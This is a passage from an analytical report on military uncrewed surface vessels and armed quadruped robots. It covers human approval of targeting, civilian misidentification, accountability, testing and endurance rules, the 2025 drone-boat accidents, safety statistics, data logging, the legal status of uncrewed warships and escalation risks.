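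The same release describes CODiAQ as having "operator in the loop control", which should mean that a person approves every shot, but also describes "human supervised employment", which could mean that the robot fires unless someone stops it. It also mentions semi-autonomous capabilities, and a purely semi-autonomous weapon does not need senior review. Before a unit uses the robot, its commander should see exactly what the operator has to press and what happens if the operator presses nothing.

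The "fielding event" that Skyborne announced may not count as fielding under the directive, which uses the word for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments. But if troops use CODiAQ to fire at an enemy during a "combat evaluation", that is hard to distinguish from operational use.

Michael Trexler, the government's programme manager, said in the company's release that the robots and live-fire training would reach operators in October 2026. Neither Skyborne nor the government has publicly confirmed that the training took place. A spokesperson for US Special Operations Command separately confirmed to Janes that one of its acquisition offices was considering the HAVOC and CHAOS weapons, which is not a decision to buy them.

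### Armed robots in China, and the makers' pledge

Even less is known about armed Chinese quadrupeds. The broadcasts and press reports of 2024 to 2026, described earlier, do not establish who selects a target or fires. The simplest explanation is that a soldier watches through the robot's camera and fires by remote control, which needs no targeting software, but footage of a robot walking and shooting would look much the same if software had chosen the target.

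In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to look into customers' plans where possible. Ghost Robotics, which makes the Vision 60, did not sign.

The pledge has kept some large manufacturers from selling armed robots, but it has no enforcement mechanism, and a maker has limited control over a robot after selling it. Soldiers can bolt a rifle to a commercial model without the maker's help. The footage of armed Unitree robots on Chinese television shows that legislators cannot rely on such a pledge to keep weapons off these robots, though it does not prove that Unitree broke its promise.

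### Approving a target too quickly

One objection to relying on human approval is that the operator may not have time to think. If software proposes a target every 10 seconds and a careful check takes 30, the operator can check only one in three. In the simulator study of remote ship operators described earlier, participants performed worse when they had 20 seconds to act instead of 60. Skyborne advertises that CODiAQ can rapidly engage multiple targets, and the revised targeting doctrine presents a faster pace of operations as a benefit of AI.

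Supporters of armed robots can reply that a machine gives its operator more time to decide. A soldier at a street corner may have to shoot first to survive, while someone operating a robot from behind a wall can wait and risk only the robot. This is a good argument when an attack can be delayed, but the operator loses the extra time if commanders reward speed or give one operator several armed robots. The argument also does not apply when a missile is approaching a ship, because the ship could be lost if the operator waits.

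A commander can protect the operator's time to review targets by limiting how many the software may propose in an hour, or by requiring a second person to agree. The approval rate alone does little to show whether operators are reviewing carefully. If they accept 98 of 100 recommendations, the software may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. Planting known mistakes during training would help show which is true.

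### Misreading civilians and surrender

Even fairly accurate software can point mostly at the wrong people when few of those in view are fighters. Suppose a robot dog sees 100 people in a street, of whom two are fighters. Its software correctly flags 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians:

Fighters flagged: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

Civilians flagged: 98 × 0.05 = 4.9

On average, about 72 percent of the people flagged (4.9 of every 6.8) would be civilians. An operator who trusts the software because it is "95 percent accurate" would approve more attacks on civilians than on fighters. Buyers should therefore ask how many false alarms the software raises in places like those where the robot will work.

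Surrender is even harder to recognize, because it changes a person's status but may hardly change their appearance. The law of war forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Software that detects rifles may still flag a soldier who has just put one down. At sea, a crew may stop the engines, lower the flag or take to life rafts, but if an explosive boat has lost its link, no operator will see them do so.

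People misread these situations too, particularly when they are tired or frightened, and a camera with good night vision may show a raised hand that a soldier would miss. That supports using software to warn an operator against firing. It is a weaker argument for letting software fire, because a person can ask why someone is running or wait to see what they do next, and no public evidence shows that current systems can do this reliably. WFTV reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross also objects that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet with a known trajectory.

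Restricting autonomous fire to objects would avoid some of these errors. The 2012 directive barred supervised defensive weapons from selecting humans as targets, and the matching exemptions from senior review in the 2023 version cover only weapons that target materiel. Neither restriction bans autonomous weapons that target people, but the 2023 version requires senior review for them.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack

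If a machine kills civilians, several people may have contributed without any of them intending it. The commander may have set the area of operation, the operator trusted the system's label for a target, a developer chose the training images and a technician installed a software update. On some vessels, the operator may be a contractor. Criminal law usually requires intent or recklessness, so a court might find that none of them is criminally liable.

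Under the Pentagon's directive, people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, and department staff remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no court convicts anyone.

The reply works well when someone made a clear choice, such as sending an explosive boat to a particular pier, but less well when a weapon selects its own target, because the commander may have approved a reasonable area and the operator may have had no warning. Requiring a person to approve the attack doesn't solve this if that person sees only a label and a button. They may get the blame for a mistake they had no realistic chance of catching.

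The directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit, but investigators need more than a log of the machine's movements. For each attack, a unit should record what the operator saw, what the software recommended, who selected the target, who authorised release and how long they had to decide. It should also record the last moment when someone could have stopped the attack, and whether the link was working then.

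## Testing before service and learning from accidents

Before a USV sails alone or a quadruped walks among troops, its owner needs evidence that it steers properly, keeps running and responds to its supervisors' commands. No single test can provide all this evidence, so a sensible programme starts with tests in which a failure harms nobody, then makes the tests harder as the machine passes them.

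### The stages of testing

| Stage | Ship | Legged robot | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software steers through thousands of imaginary encounters | Software walks an imaginary robot over slopes and stairs | Anything the programmers left out |
| Component endurance | An engine runs for weeks | A leg motor runs for weeks on a stand | How the parts work together |
| Trial with people at hand | A crew aboard or in a chase boat can take over | A safety operator walks alongside | What would have happened without those people |
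| Trial with nobody at hand | The ship sails alone while a control station watches | The robot patrols out of its handler's sight | How ordinary units will use the machine |
| Independent operational test | Sailors give the ship realistic tasks and outsiders judge the results | Soldiers do the same with the robot | Rare failures, and anything a later update changes |

Buyers need to know which stage of testing a performance claim comes from before they can judge it. In July 2025 the US Navy asked companies offering uncrewed ships to state how far they had verified each claim and by what method, according to the Congressional Research Service. The methods the Navy listed included trials on the water, modelling, and hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the ship's real control equipment to a simulated sea.

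Safety crews make trials less dangerous but the results harder to interpret. If a chase boat crew stops a USV 200 metres from a yacht, the log contains no collision, and nobody learns whether the software would have turned the vessel in time. Testers should count each takeover as a failure unless they can show that the machine would have avoided an accident without it.

In October 2026 the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American company Anduril announced that they had demonstrated a converted 368-ton vessel near Long Beach. About 40 officials watched, including some from the US Navy and Coast Guard, according to The Vanguard USA's *HD Hyundai and Anduril test autonomous USV off Long Beach*. In three and a half hours the vessel changed missions, sailed in formation and responded to engine malfunctions. The demonstration covered a useful range of tasks, but the officials' presence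 did not make it independent. In an independent test, someone other than the maker would choose the faults and set the pass marks beforehand. The Army's safety check of CODiAQ came closer to an independent test because government testers ran it.

### Thirty days without touching the engine

Congress set its clearest test for the machinery in the 2021 defence act, which required an engine system to run for 720 hours (30 days) without repairs, maintenance or other human intervention before the Navy could use it on a large USV. According to a notice in SAM Daily (2021), the Navy planned to let engine makers run the test at their own sites, possibly with witnesses from the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships.

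According to the Navy, one 1,550-kilowatt Caterpillar engine in Chesapeake, Virginia, ran for 100 hours of preliminary tests and then for the full 720-hour test. *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems* (Wilson, 2024) reports that six engine systems had passed by December 2024.

These are much better tests than a short run at the dock, but each pass is a single result. If breakdowns occur at random, an engine that fails once every 30 days on average has a 37 percent chance of passing the test. Six successful runs by the same type of engine would be better evidence of that type's reliability than one run by each of six types. A test on land also does not expose the machinery to rolling, salt spray and the shock of hitting waves.

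In December 2025 Congress replaced the rule with one that covers medium USVs as well as large ones. The 720-hour test now applies to the main propulsion system, including its fuel and lubricating oil, and to the equipment that generates and distributes electricity. Companies can run the test on land or at sea if the systems match those on the vessel.

The new rule also sets a later deadline for the engine test. The old rule required engines to pass before the large USV could enter formal development. Now the contract must require the test, and the Navy cannot accept a vessel until its secretary certifies to Congress that the test succeeded. A company could therefore have several hulls under construction when it discovers that the engine is unreliable. Until the secretary certifies the result, the Navy can pay no more than 80 percent in contract financing, or 90 percent to a small business.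 On a $40 million vessel, the Navy would withhold at least $8 million from a large company until then.

Unless a later law has changed the rule, the Navy's September 2026 agreements for medium USVs must include this requirement. Naval Today's report on the Navy's announcement, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026), does not mention it, so an auditor should ask to see the clause.

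### From 25 proposals to 30 ships

The Navy opened its medium USV competition on 26 March 2026, according to Fox Rothschild's *Turn The Lights Back On* (2026), a law firm's account of a later court case. The Navy rated each of the 25 proposals pass or fail on vessel design, readiness to manufacture and plan for a test on the water, and seven advanced, according to National Law Review's *Can You Protest an Other Transaction?* (2026).

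The U.S. Navy (2026) named the seven companies on 29 May: Birdon, Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII), Leidos, PacMar Technologies, Saronic and Sea Machines. Each would receive $15 million for completing the sea trial. The trials were to start in June and finish by October.

The Navy wanted a vessel that could carry 25 metric tons for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of four to eight feet. The vessel also had to follow the COLREGs by day and night, stay within set boundaries, and keep navigating with all its radio and radar transmissions switched off, according to TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again*.

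An emergency stop, which the Navy defined as a rapid engine shutdown that leaves the vessel adrift, was listed only as a desired feature. Some or all of the companies may have fitted one anyway, but a supervisor would reasonably expect it to be required.

On 29 September the Navy ordered ten vessels each from Galliano, HII and Saronic. Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines received their $15 million and can compete for later orders. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026) lists Birdon among the companies that completed testing, but The Vanguard USA, citing USNI News, reports that Birdon did not meet the requirements. The second account is more likely, since Birdon was the only one of the seven companies to get neither an order nor the $15 million.

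The trials examined how well each vessel perceived its surroundings, followed the COLREGs and completed a long mission. The vessels averaged about 14 knots in the 26-hour run on a single command. A 2,500-mile voyage at 25 knots would take 100 hours, so this run alone could not show that a vessel met the range requirement.

The public record does not show how many other ships the vessels met, how close they passed, what weather they faced, how many mistakes the Navy allowed, or whether escorts followed them. Some of this may be secret. Gassler, who then ran the programme, said the tests would combine the demands of several missions, some needing more complex autonomy than others, but that she could not discuss the missions themselves.

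The three winners of Navy orders did not necessarily have the best software. Chris Miller, Gassler's acting replacement, said the Navy had weighed autonomy together with design, production schedule and cost.

### Testing one boat and buying another

Gassler expected some companies to run their software on a surrogate, a different boat from the one they would build. This lets the Navy see the software early, but software that has learned how one hull turns and stops may predict another's movements wrongly. She said the Navy would therefore repeat the endurance test on the production vessel and run a full regression test of its autonomy. A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works.

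The first vessels are due by the end of September 2027. By then the Navy will have been committed to 30 of them for a year, so failing one will be awkward and expensive. Skipping a separate prototype phase saves about a year, according to Gassler, and makes companies show a working boat before they get paid. This approach is worthwhile if the Navy is willing to refuse delivery. Outsiders could judge that willingness more easily if the Navy published the pass marks before the retests.

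A surrogate vessel can also differ too much from the planned ship to be acceptable for testing. Blue Water Autonomy offered a catamaran for testing but planned to build a single-hulled ship. The Navy rated its proposal unacceptable, and a federal court found this rating reasonable in late October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Court orders Navy to reevaluate Saildrone MUSV bid* (2026).

Saildrone fared better in the same case. The Navy had excluded it because the loaded weights in a summary document exceeded the vessel's stated maximum. The judge found that the Navy had let Sea Machines advance despite a similar problem, and gave the Navy 60 days to evaluate Saildrone again. Until then, the Navy can commit no more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production. The case showed that the Navy had applied one of its entry tests unevenly, which is a reason to look closely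 at how it applied the others. It did not examine how safely any of the vessels steer.

A second round of the competition could begin testing on 16 November, with proposals accepted over five years. This round has no high-speed or refuelling requirement. Miller told reporters that he was easing some of the harder demands to keep enough companies competing. Dropping the speed requirement may not reduce safety at sea, because slower vessels have more time to avoid a collision. Relaxing the navigation tests could reduce it, so an auditor should check that they stayed the same.

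### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has focused more on how the Navy manages these programmes than on how it tests the boats. GAO's 2022 report *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* found that the Navy was not measuring progress towards its goals, including progress on the information technology needed to operate vessels without crews. The lack of such measurements makes it hard to decide when software is ready for a vessel to sail without a safety crew.

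GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) is the public version of a secret report from March 2025. GAO interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the Navy squadrons and centres that do most of the testing. It found that leadership changes and shifting priorities had slowed the work for over a decade. It criticised the Navy for fixing its Large USV's requirements early, which made the design hard to adapt. It recommended managing robotic systems as one portfolio and pointed to companies that build, test and revise in short cycles.

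The Navy agreed with the recommendations and has since reorganised the offices that buy these systems. The auditors finished their work in March 2025, so their report does not assess the accidents of that summer or the trials of 2026.

Anyone overseeing the medium USVs should ask whether an outside body, such as the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), will test them with ordinary sailors in charge. In *Prototype Warfare*, Richards (2026) argues that using a vessel repeatedly alongside destroyers and supply ships can help answer questions that a long solo voyage cannot, such as how a commander should use it when communications are poor.

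### Two accidents off California

At 3:28 p.m. on 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

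The second accident came a few weeks later, in the July test in which one drone boat rode over a stalled one. Officials were still working on the stalled boat's software when the other struck its starboard side. Reuters obtained videos and identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) uses the video to identify the stalled boat as probably a Saronic Corsair and the other as probably a BlackSea GARC. The striking boat was moving fast and seemed to continue on its course afterwards.

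An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. In such a breakdown, one program might send a stop command while another keeps applying the last throttle setting. The table shows what is known about each kind of cause.

| Cause | Capsized support boat, June | Boat-on-boat collision, July |
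|---|---|---|
| Software | Involved, according to Reuters' source; the Navy did not say whether a technical fault sent the engine command | A software fault was under repair on the stalled boat; why the other boat failed to avoid it is not public |
| Communication between programs | Involved, according to Reuters' source; details not public | Involved, according to Reuters' source; details not public |
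| Human | The Maritime Executive attributes the command to a person, but the Navy had not confirmed this | Involved, according to Reuters' source; who did what is not public |

The more worrying failure in July was that the other boat hit the stalled one, since a stalled engine is an ordinary fault and a drifting boat is one of the easier obstacles to predict. The moving boat's sensors may have failed to detect a low hull among the waves, its operators may have switched off collision avoidance for the test, or it may have relied on a position report that the stalled boat had stopped updating. Each explanation calls for a different repair, so "software and human error" is too vague a diagnosis to prevent a repeat.

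After the June accident, the Navy held a safety stand-down, a pause in work to review safety, and began adding safety procedures, which it did not describe. One sensible measure would be a physical switch to disconnect the engine controls before towing, because it would block a mistaken command from a person or a program.

Reuters reported that after the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, so the pause is not evidence that L3Harris's software caused the collision. The company said it stood behind the product's safety.

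BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by that August, according to The Maritime Executive. If the fault was in software they all carried, each one needed the same correction.

Earlier tests may not have covered the conditions in which the boats failed. According to the Navy, a prototype from another small-USV project, sUSV Next, passed assessments of its seakeeping and its "single-agent" autonomy (one boat acting by itself) before production began in January 2025. It is unclear whether either accident involved a boat from that project, but testing one boat alone cannot show how it will react when a nearby boat breaks down.

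### What 14,000 safe hours can prove

Leidos claims 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation. If this means 14,000 hours without a collision, statisticians can use the rule of three to estimate how high the true collision rate could be.

If collisions happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in 14,000 hours is e^(−14,000λ). The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

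e^(−14,000λ) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 3 ÷ 14,000

That is about one collision every 4,700 hours. Thirty ships that each spend 4,000 hours a year under way would total 120,000 hours:

120,000 × 3 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 26 collisions a year

Based on the record alone, 26 is the upper bound at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It is not a forecast, and the true number could be close to zero. The next table shows how the bound changes if the record is slightly different.

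| Record | Upper bound for 30 ships, collisions a year |
|---|---|
| 14,000 hours, no collisions | 26 |
| 14,000 hours, one collision | 41 |
| 14,000 hours, five takeovers that each prevented a collision | 90 |
| 2,000 hours on the current software, no collisions | 180 |
| 360,000 hours, no collisions | 1 |

In the third row, each takeover counts as a collision that would otherwise have happened. One ship would have to sail nonstop for 41 years to reach the figure in the last row. The 26-hour trial proves far less, because a vessel that made a serious mistake every nine hours on average would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of finishing the trial without making one.

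The calculation also favours Leidos, because it assumes that all 14,000 hours came from the same ship, software and conditions. Hours from a 41-metre trimaran may be weak evidence of how a broader ship that turns more slowly would perform. An hour in empty ocean barely tests collision avoidance, so the number of close encounters would be a better measure than the number of hours. If an escort warned other boats away, the software did not have to avoid them. None of the 30 ships on order will come from Leidos, so their makers need their own records.

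Other companies' totals have the same weakness. Saildrone says its fleet has covered more than 2.5 million nautical miles since 2012, according to Defense News. This is strong evidence that the company can keep vessels at sea, but weaker evidence about Spectre, the design it offered the Navy, unless Spectre itself covered much of that distance.

Examiners can license a ship's officer after a few tests, without requiring 360,000 safe hours, because they have long experience of how people learn and what mistakes they make. A manufacturer can fairly object that software is held to a stricter standard, but there is much less experience with navigation software, which may handle a thousand crossings correctly and then fail because of low sun on wet paint. Buyers should ask for simulations, near-miss records and code inspections, which can all strengthen the case for a vessel and are the only practical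 way to make that case before the fleet has sailed for several years.

### When an update undoes a test

A test result applies to the version of the software that passed. A small correction to a fuel gauge probably leaves the collision tests valid, but a change to how the ship tracks other vessels invalidates them, and the testers should run them again.

The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to contain. Engineers might retrain a camera system on pictures of trawlers because it keeps missing their nets. The training adjusts numbers that the network uses for every object, so it may get better at recognising trawlers but worse at recognising kayaks. Testers can't rule this out by reading the code, so they have to recheck kayaks and everything else the ship needs to recognise. Retraining a quadruped's walking policy creates the same problem.

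Physical changes also matter, because a heavier container on a vessel's deck or a new weapon on a robot's back alters how the machine moves, even if the software stays the same.

If every update reset the count of hours to zero, a company that improved its software monthly would never build up much of a record. Resetting the count would also conflict with the short cycles that GAO's auditors favour. Richards notes that commercial autonomy software changes much faster than the institutions that buy weapons were built to handle. One workable answer is to sort updates by what they could affect. Testers can check a new screen colour in an afternoon. After a change to perception or steering, they can replay old sensor recordings through the new version, run the full set of simulated encounters, and repeat a short trial at sea. Hours logged on the old version still count for something if the replay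 shows that the new version makes the same choices.

Someone also has to control when software updates arrive. If a contractor can send one to a ship under way, the commander who approved the voyage may no longer know what software is steering it. A simple rule would be to require the commander's agreement before any update reaches a machine on a mission, and to make sure the crew ashore can restore the previous version.

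### The logs an investigator needs

With a good log, investigators could have settled the main question about the June accident in minutes, because it would show which device or program sent the engine command. For July, they would need the moving boat's list of contacts. If the stalled boat was missing from the list, the sensors or tracking failed. If it was there, the fault lay in the planning, the controls or the settings. A useful record includes:

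- the exact software version, trained model and settings in use;
- the raw camera, radar and position data, as well as what the software concluded from them;
- each contact's estimated course, speed and closest point of approach;
- every command, with the time and the person or program that sent it;
- who or what was in control, and every change of control;
- the state and delay of each communications link;
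- what the engine and rudder actually did after each command;
- each alarm, and how long someone took to respond.

For a legged robot, investigators can use records of joint angles, motor currents and foot contacts instead of the engine and rudder data they would use for a vessel. From these they can tell whether the robot slipped, hit something or lost power before it fell.

All the clocks have to be synchronized, because if the control station's clock runs three seconds ahead of the boat's, a command that arrived too late may appear to have arrived in time. The log also has to survive an accident. A boat can send a summary ashore during the voyage and keep the bulky video in a sealed recorder that floats free if the boat sinks.

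Investigators also need a legal right to the data. TWZ reports that the Navy asked the medium USV companies to propose terms, including data rights, for vessels it would own and operate. If a contractor owns and operates the vessel instead, the company whose software may have caused a collision could also hold the only record of it. Before the first voyage, the contract should therefore entitle the Navy to a complete copy of the data and the tools to read it.

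Units should also keep the logs of near misses. Thirty ships may have few collisions in a year but hundreds of passes that came closer than planned. Nobody is hurt in these passes, and each one shows how the software behaves.

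## Operating near rival forces: legal status, seizure and escalation

Most crews that meet a USV only want to avoid hitting it, but a rival navy's crew may want to photograph it, drive it away or seize it. Lawyers disagree about how much legal protection a USV has, which also affects what its owner may lawfully do if someone sinks it.

### Whether a ship without a crew can be a warship

Under Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry that state's markings, be under the command of a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". A navy can easily paint its markings on a USV and put an officer in charge. The main dispute is whether remote operators count as the crew.

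Warships have sovereign immunity, so another state's officials may not board, search or seize them in peacetime. In war, only warships may blockade a coast or capture merchant ships.

The American position appears in *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), which the U.S. Marine Corps issues with the Navy and the Coast Guard. Under the handbook, a warship may be "remotely commanded, crewed, and operated", with neither its commanding officer nor its crew aboard. The handbook treats every uncrewed system the US Navy owns as immune from foreign jurisdiction, but gives a ship's navigation rights only to those flagged as ships. Two Naval War College lawyers explain in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) that a USV that will fight must either be designated a warship by the Navy's top admiral or launch from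 a warship. By that standard, the Corsairs that struck Bandar Abbas had to meet one of these conditions, and an auditor could ask for the record showing that they did.

*From technology to law*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, takes the opposite view. It accepts that an officer can command a warship from ashore, but argues that the crew must be aboard. On this reading, an armed USV with nobody aboard is a weapon, closer to a naval mine or a torpedo than to a warship. The table shows the consequences of each reading.

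| Question | If the USV is a warship | If the USV is a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| May foreign officials seize it in peacetime? | No | Its classification gives no protection, though its government use might |
| May it cross another state's territorial sea? | Yes, if its passage is innocent | It has no right to |
| Is destroying it an armed attack on its owner? | Possibly, which would allow self-defence | Not by itself, though it may still be an unlawful use of force |
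| May it blockade a coast or capture ships in war? | Yes | No, but its owner may use it as it would a torpedo |

Article 29 requires a warship to be manned but does not say where the crew must be. Its history supports the American reading. In *The Warship's Remote Operator* (2024), Cheema and Sarandinaki, two Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, trace the conditions on command and crew to a 1907 convention. That convention followed the abolition of privateering, in which states licensed private ships to plunder an enemy's trade. The lawyers argue that the conditions were meant to keep fighting ships under state control and military discipline. A sailor operating a ship from a console is under both. Marine Technology News reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence took a similar view in evidence to the House of Lords in 2021, but the same article describes the legal position as unsettled.

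The historical argument weakens as human control decreases. Software cannot hold an officer's commission, so a vessel that nobody can direct or stop fits Article 29 poorly, even if the article allows a crew to be ashore. The 2025 Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare accepts that warships may be autonomous or remotely crewed, but classes the explosive boats used in the Russia–Ukraine war as weapons. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 does not mention explosives. The manual's approach could also class a Corsair on patrol as a warship but an otherwise identical one carrying a warhead as a weapon.

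In *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by a Chinese research body, maritime policy analyst Mark Valencia (2022) accuses the United States of rewriting a treaty it has never ratified. He is right that a handbook for American officers cannot bind other states. His argument that most Navy drones are not vessels, because they do not transport anything, is weaker, since one definition he quotes covers any craft "capable of being used" for transport, and a Corsair drone has since carried two soldiers.

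### Where it may go, and who is in charge

Ships of all states have a right of innocent passage through another country's territorial sea, which usually extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. They lose that right if they gather information that harms the coastal state's security. A USV on a surveillance mission therefore has no right to pass through a rival's territorial sea, whether or not it is legally a warship.

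The exclusive economic zone extends from the edge of the territorial sea to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Iran prohibits military activities there that it considers contrary to its interests, and India, Malaysia and Thailand also have restrictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-Iran sea drone dispute highlights vast scope for conflict over unmanned vessels*. The United States regards such limits as infringing freedom of navigation. A USV in one of these zones may therefore break the coastal state's law while complying with its owner's.

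Using contractors can also make a vessel's legal status less clear. Under the American handbook, military personnel must direct and carry out any attack from an uncrewed platform. Putting a civilian captain aboard could turn a warship into an auxiliary, a support vessel that is still immune but may not carry out attacks. Cheema and Sarandinaki raise this problem because two Overlord ships, Ranger and Mariner, crossed the Pacific in 2023 with civilian mariners on the bridge. It is also harder to show that a distant officer is in command if a civilian can override that officer by pressing a stop button. Before a contractor-run vessel goes near a rival, its supervisor should know who owns it, which flag it carries and which officer can give its operator orders.

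The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships does not help here because it excludes warships. The exclusion appears in an advanced draft of the code, according to *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026). The IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, for entry into force in January 2032.

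The code could still influence the argument indirectly, because it makes a ship's master responsible even when the master is ashore, and so makes remote command seem less unusual. Friedman also points out that an autonomous ship may collect information unintentionally, which could lead a coastal state to question whether the ship's passage is innocent. Naval USVs have the same problem, since the cameras that help them avoid fishing boats can also record a naval base.

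### Three seizures and how they ended

| Date | What was taken | By whom | Time held | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Underwater glider, South China Sea | Chinese navy | About four days | Handed to an American destroyer after a diplomatic protest |
| 29–30 August 2022 | Saildrone Explorer, Persian Gulf | Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy | About four hours | Tow line dropped with an American ship and helicopter present |
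| 1–2 September 2022 | Two Saildrone Explorers, Red Sea | Iran's regular navy | About 18 hours | Released after contact with two American destroyers |

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese ship took an underwater glider that the US survey ship USNS Bowditch was about to pick up, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The Bowditch was 500 yards away and had already recovered another glider. The seized glider had been collecting data on the water's temperature, salinity and clarity, which can help a navy interpret sonar. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016) reports that the Americans demanded it back by radio, and that the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but left with the glider, saying they were returning to normal operations.

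The glider cost about $150,000 and carried a warning in English not to remove it from the water. The Pentagon called it a sovereign immune vessel, a strong claim for a device that had been following a pre-programmed route. China returned it near where its navy had taken it, according to DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). The two governments were able to talk after their crews had failed to. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman credited military communication channels with helping to prevent miscalculation (Lincoln Daily News' *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*).

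In August 2022 the U.S. Navy found an Iranian support ship towing one of its uncrewed Saildrone vessels at about 11 p.m. The Navy sent the patrol ship USS Thunderbolt and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the Saildrone about four hours later, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022). A Navy spokesman told Breaking Defense (2022) that the Thunderbolt's crew had tried several times to contact the Iranians. NAVCENT said the Saildrone stored no sensitive information, which presumably made it easier for the Navy to wait.

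Two days later the Iranian frigate Jamaran lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea. Iran and the US Navy gave conflicting accounts of the reason. Janes relays Iranian reports that the crew had repeatedly found the vessels in shipping lanes and had warned their operators. The US Navy replied that the vessels were at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane and had worked in the area for more than 200 days without incident (NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022)). Complete position and radio logs could largely settle where the vessels were and whether their operators had been warned.

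All three disputes ended without reported shots or casualties. But the Americans had crewed ships nearby each time, and in the Red Sea they sent two destroyers and two helicopters to recover two unarmed Saildrones. The Saildrones carried no one, but recovering them brought hundreds of sailors close to an Iranian warship during a tense dispute. An owner with no ship nearby might have had to choose between losing the vessel and threatening force from a distance.

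### How an encounter could escalate

An ordinary manoeuvre can look hostile. A USV that gives way to a crossing warship may turn to pass behind it, which can briefly point the USV's bow at the warship. Its software is following the traffic rules, but an officer who has studied the Black Sea attacks may think an attack has begun. At 35 knots, a boat two nautical miles away could reach the ship in under three and a half minutes, so a cautious captain may fire before finding out whether it is attacking.

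The officer would normally call the boat by radio. If its control station does not relay the call, or the operator is busy with another vessel, nobody answers. Silence that would be suspicious from a crewed ship may mean only that the USV has a poor satellite link. Crewed ships do not always give a useful reply either, as the Bowditch's sailors found.

The two drone boats that collided off California in 2025 were both in a US Navy test, so the accident led to repairs and a review. If one of them had hit a rival's patrol boat and killed a sailor, the rival's government would have had to decide whether to believe that a software fault caused the collision. It might have expected to see the logs, which the drone boat's owner might not have wanted to share.

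Commanders can accept greater risks with a USV because nobody is aboard. This is an advantage in war but less clearly one in peacetime, when a commander might send a USV closer to a rival's base than any crewed ship would go. The rival may also act more boldly, because seizing or sinking an empty boat seems less serious than attacking sailors.

*The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones*, a paper from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, warns that unclear legal status invites exploitation and raises the risk of unintended conflict. If one government thinks it has removed equipment from the sea and the other thinks someone has attacked its warship, each may regard the other's next step as an overreaction. Warship status would discourage some seizures, but it would also give the owner a stronger reason to respond with force when one happens.

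### The case that empty vessels calm a crisis

When a state loses an uncrewed machine, no crew are killed or captured, so its leaders can wait, protest or accept the loss. The 2016 and 2022 seizures fit this argument, as does Iran's shooting down of an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019. President Trump said afterwards that he had called off a retaliatory strike because the 150 deaths he expected were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

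Crewed ships do not always deter dangerous behaviour. According to USIP, three Iranian fast boats approached two American ships in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2022 and came within 50 yards of one, and the Americans fired a warning flare. A collision could have killed people on both sides, so the encounter was arguably more dangerous than the Saildrone seizures that followed, even though nobody tried to tow the American ships away.

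Even with restraint after each loss, the overall danger can rise if USVs meet rival forces more often than crewed vessels do. Suppose crewed patrols have ten such meetings a year, each with a 1 percent chance that someone opens fire, for an expected 0.1 shootings a year. If USVs halve the chance per meeting but commanders send them out often enough to have 40 meetings a year, the expected number rises to 0.2. People who worry about more frequent incidents and people who expect milder ones could both be right, so a supervisor should track how many meetings occur as well as how they end.

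Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, similarly argues in his book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones make military operations more frequent but less likely to grow into wider conflicts.

### What wargames and surveys can show

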